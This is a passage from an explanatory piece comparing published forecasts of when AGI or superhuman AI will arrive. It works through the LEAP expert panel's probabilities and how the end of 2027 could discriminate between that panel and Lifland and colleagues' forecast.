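| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| State of AI Report | October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
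| Ord | 2026 | AI that transforms the world | Median 2038, 80% range of 3 to 100 years |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI that most panelists recognize | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI that most panelists recognize | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

The experts' date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives by 2100, which they gave an 80% chance. On that assumption, they put the chance of arrival at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% lowers those chances to about 20%, 40% and 60%, so the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. This figure is approximate because it combines median answers to separate questions, but it puts the experts closer to Ng than to any other skeptic.

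Their answers also predate the autumn. In the same survey, the median expert expected AI to do 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and eight-hour tasks by 2030. Before the survey closed, a new AI model had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes. The panel might well give earlier dates now. But the *AI 2027* group had seen that model too and hardly changed its forecast in its August update, so old information can't be the whole explanation. The panel is also much larger, and its members' jobs and assumptions differ far more than those of a few colleagues working on one forecasting model.

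The end of 2027 will offer a partial test. If the expert panel's 20% chance by 2039 is spread evenly over the years, about 3% falls by then, while the middle of Lifland and colleagues' range for AI that beats top experts is 50%. The two events aren't identical, since a company could have such a system before it was on sale or before most panelists agreed about it. If the events are close enough to compare, no arrival by the end of 2027 would favor the panel by about 1.9 to 1, and an arrival would favor Lifland and colleagues by about 17 to 1.
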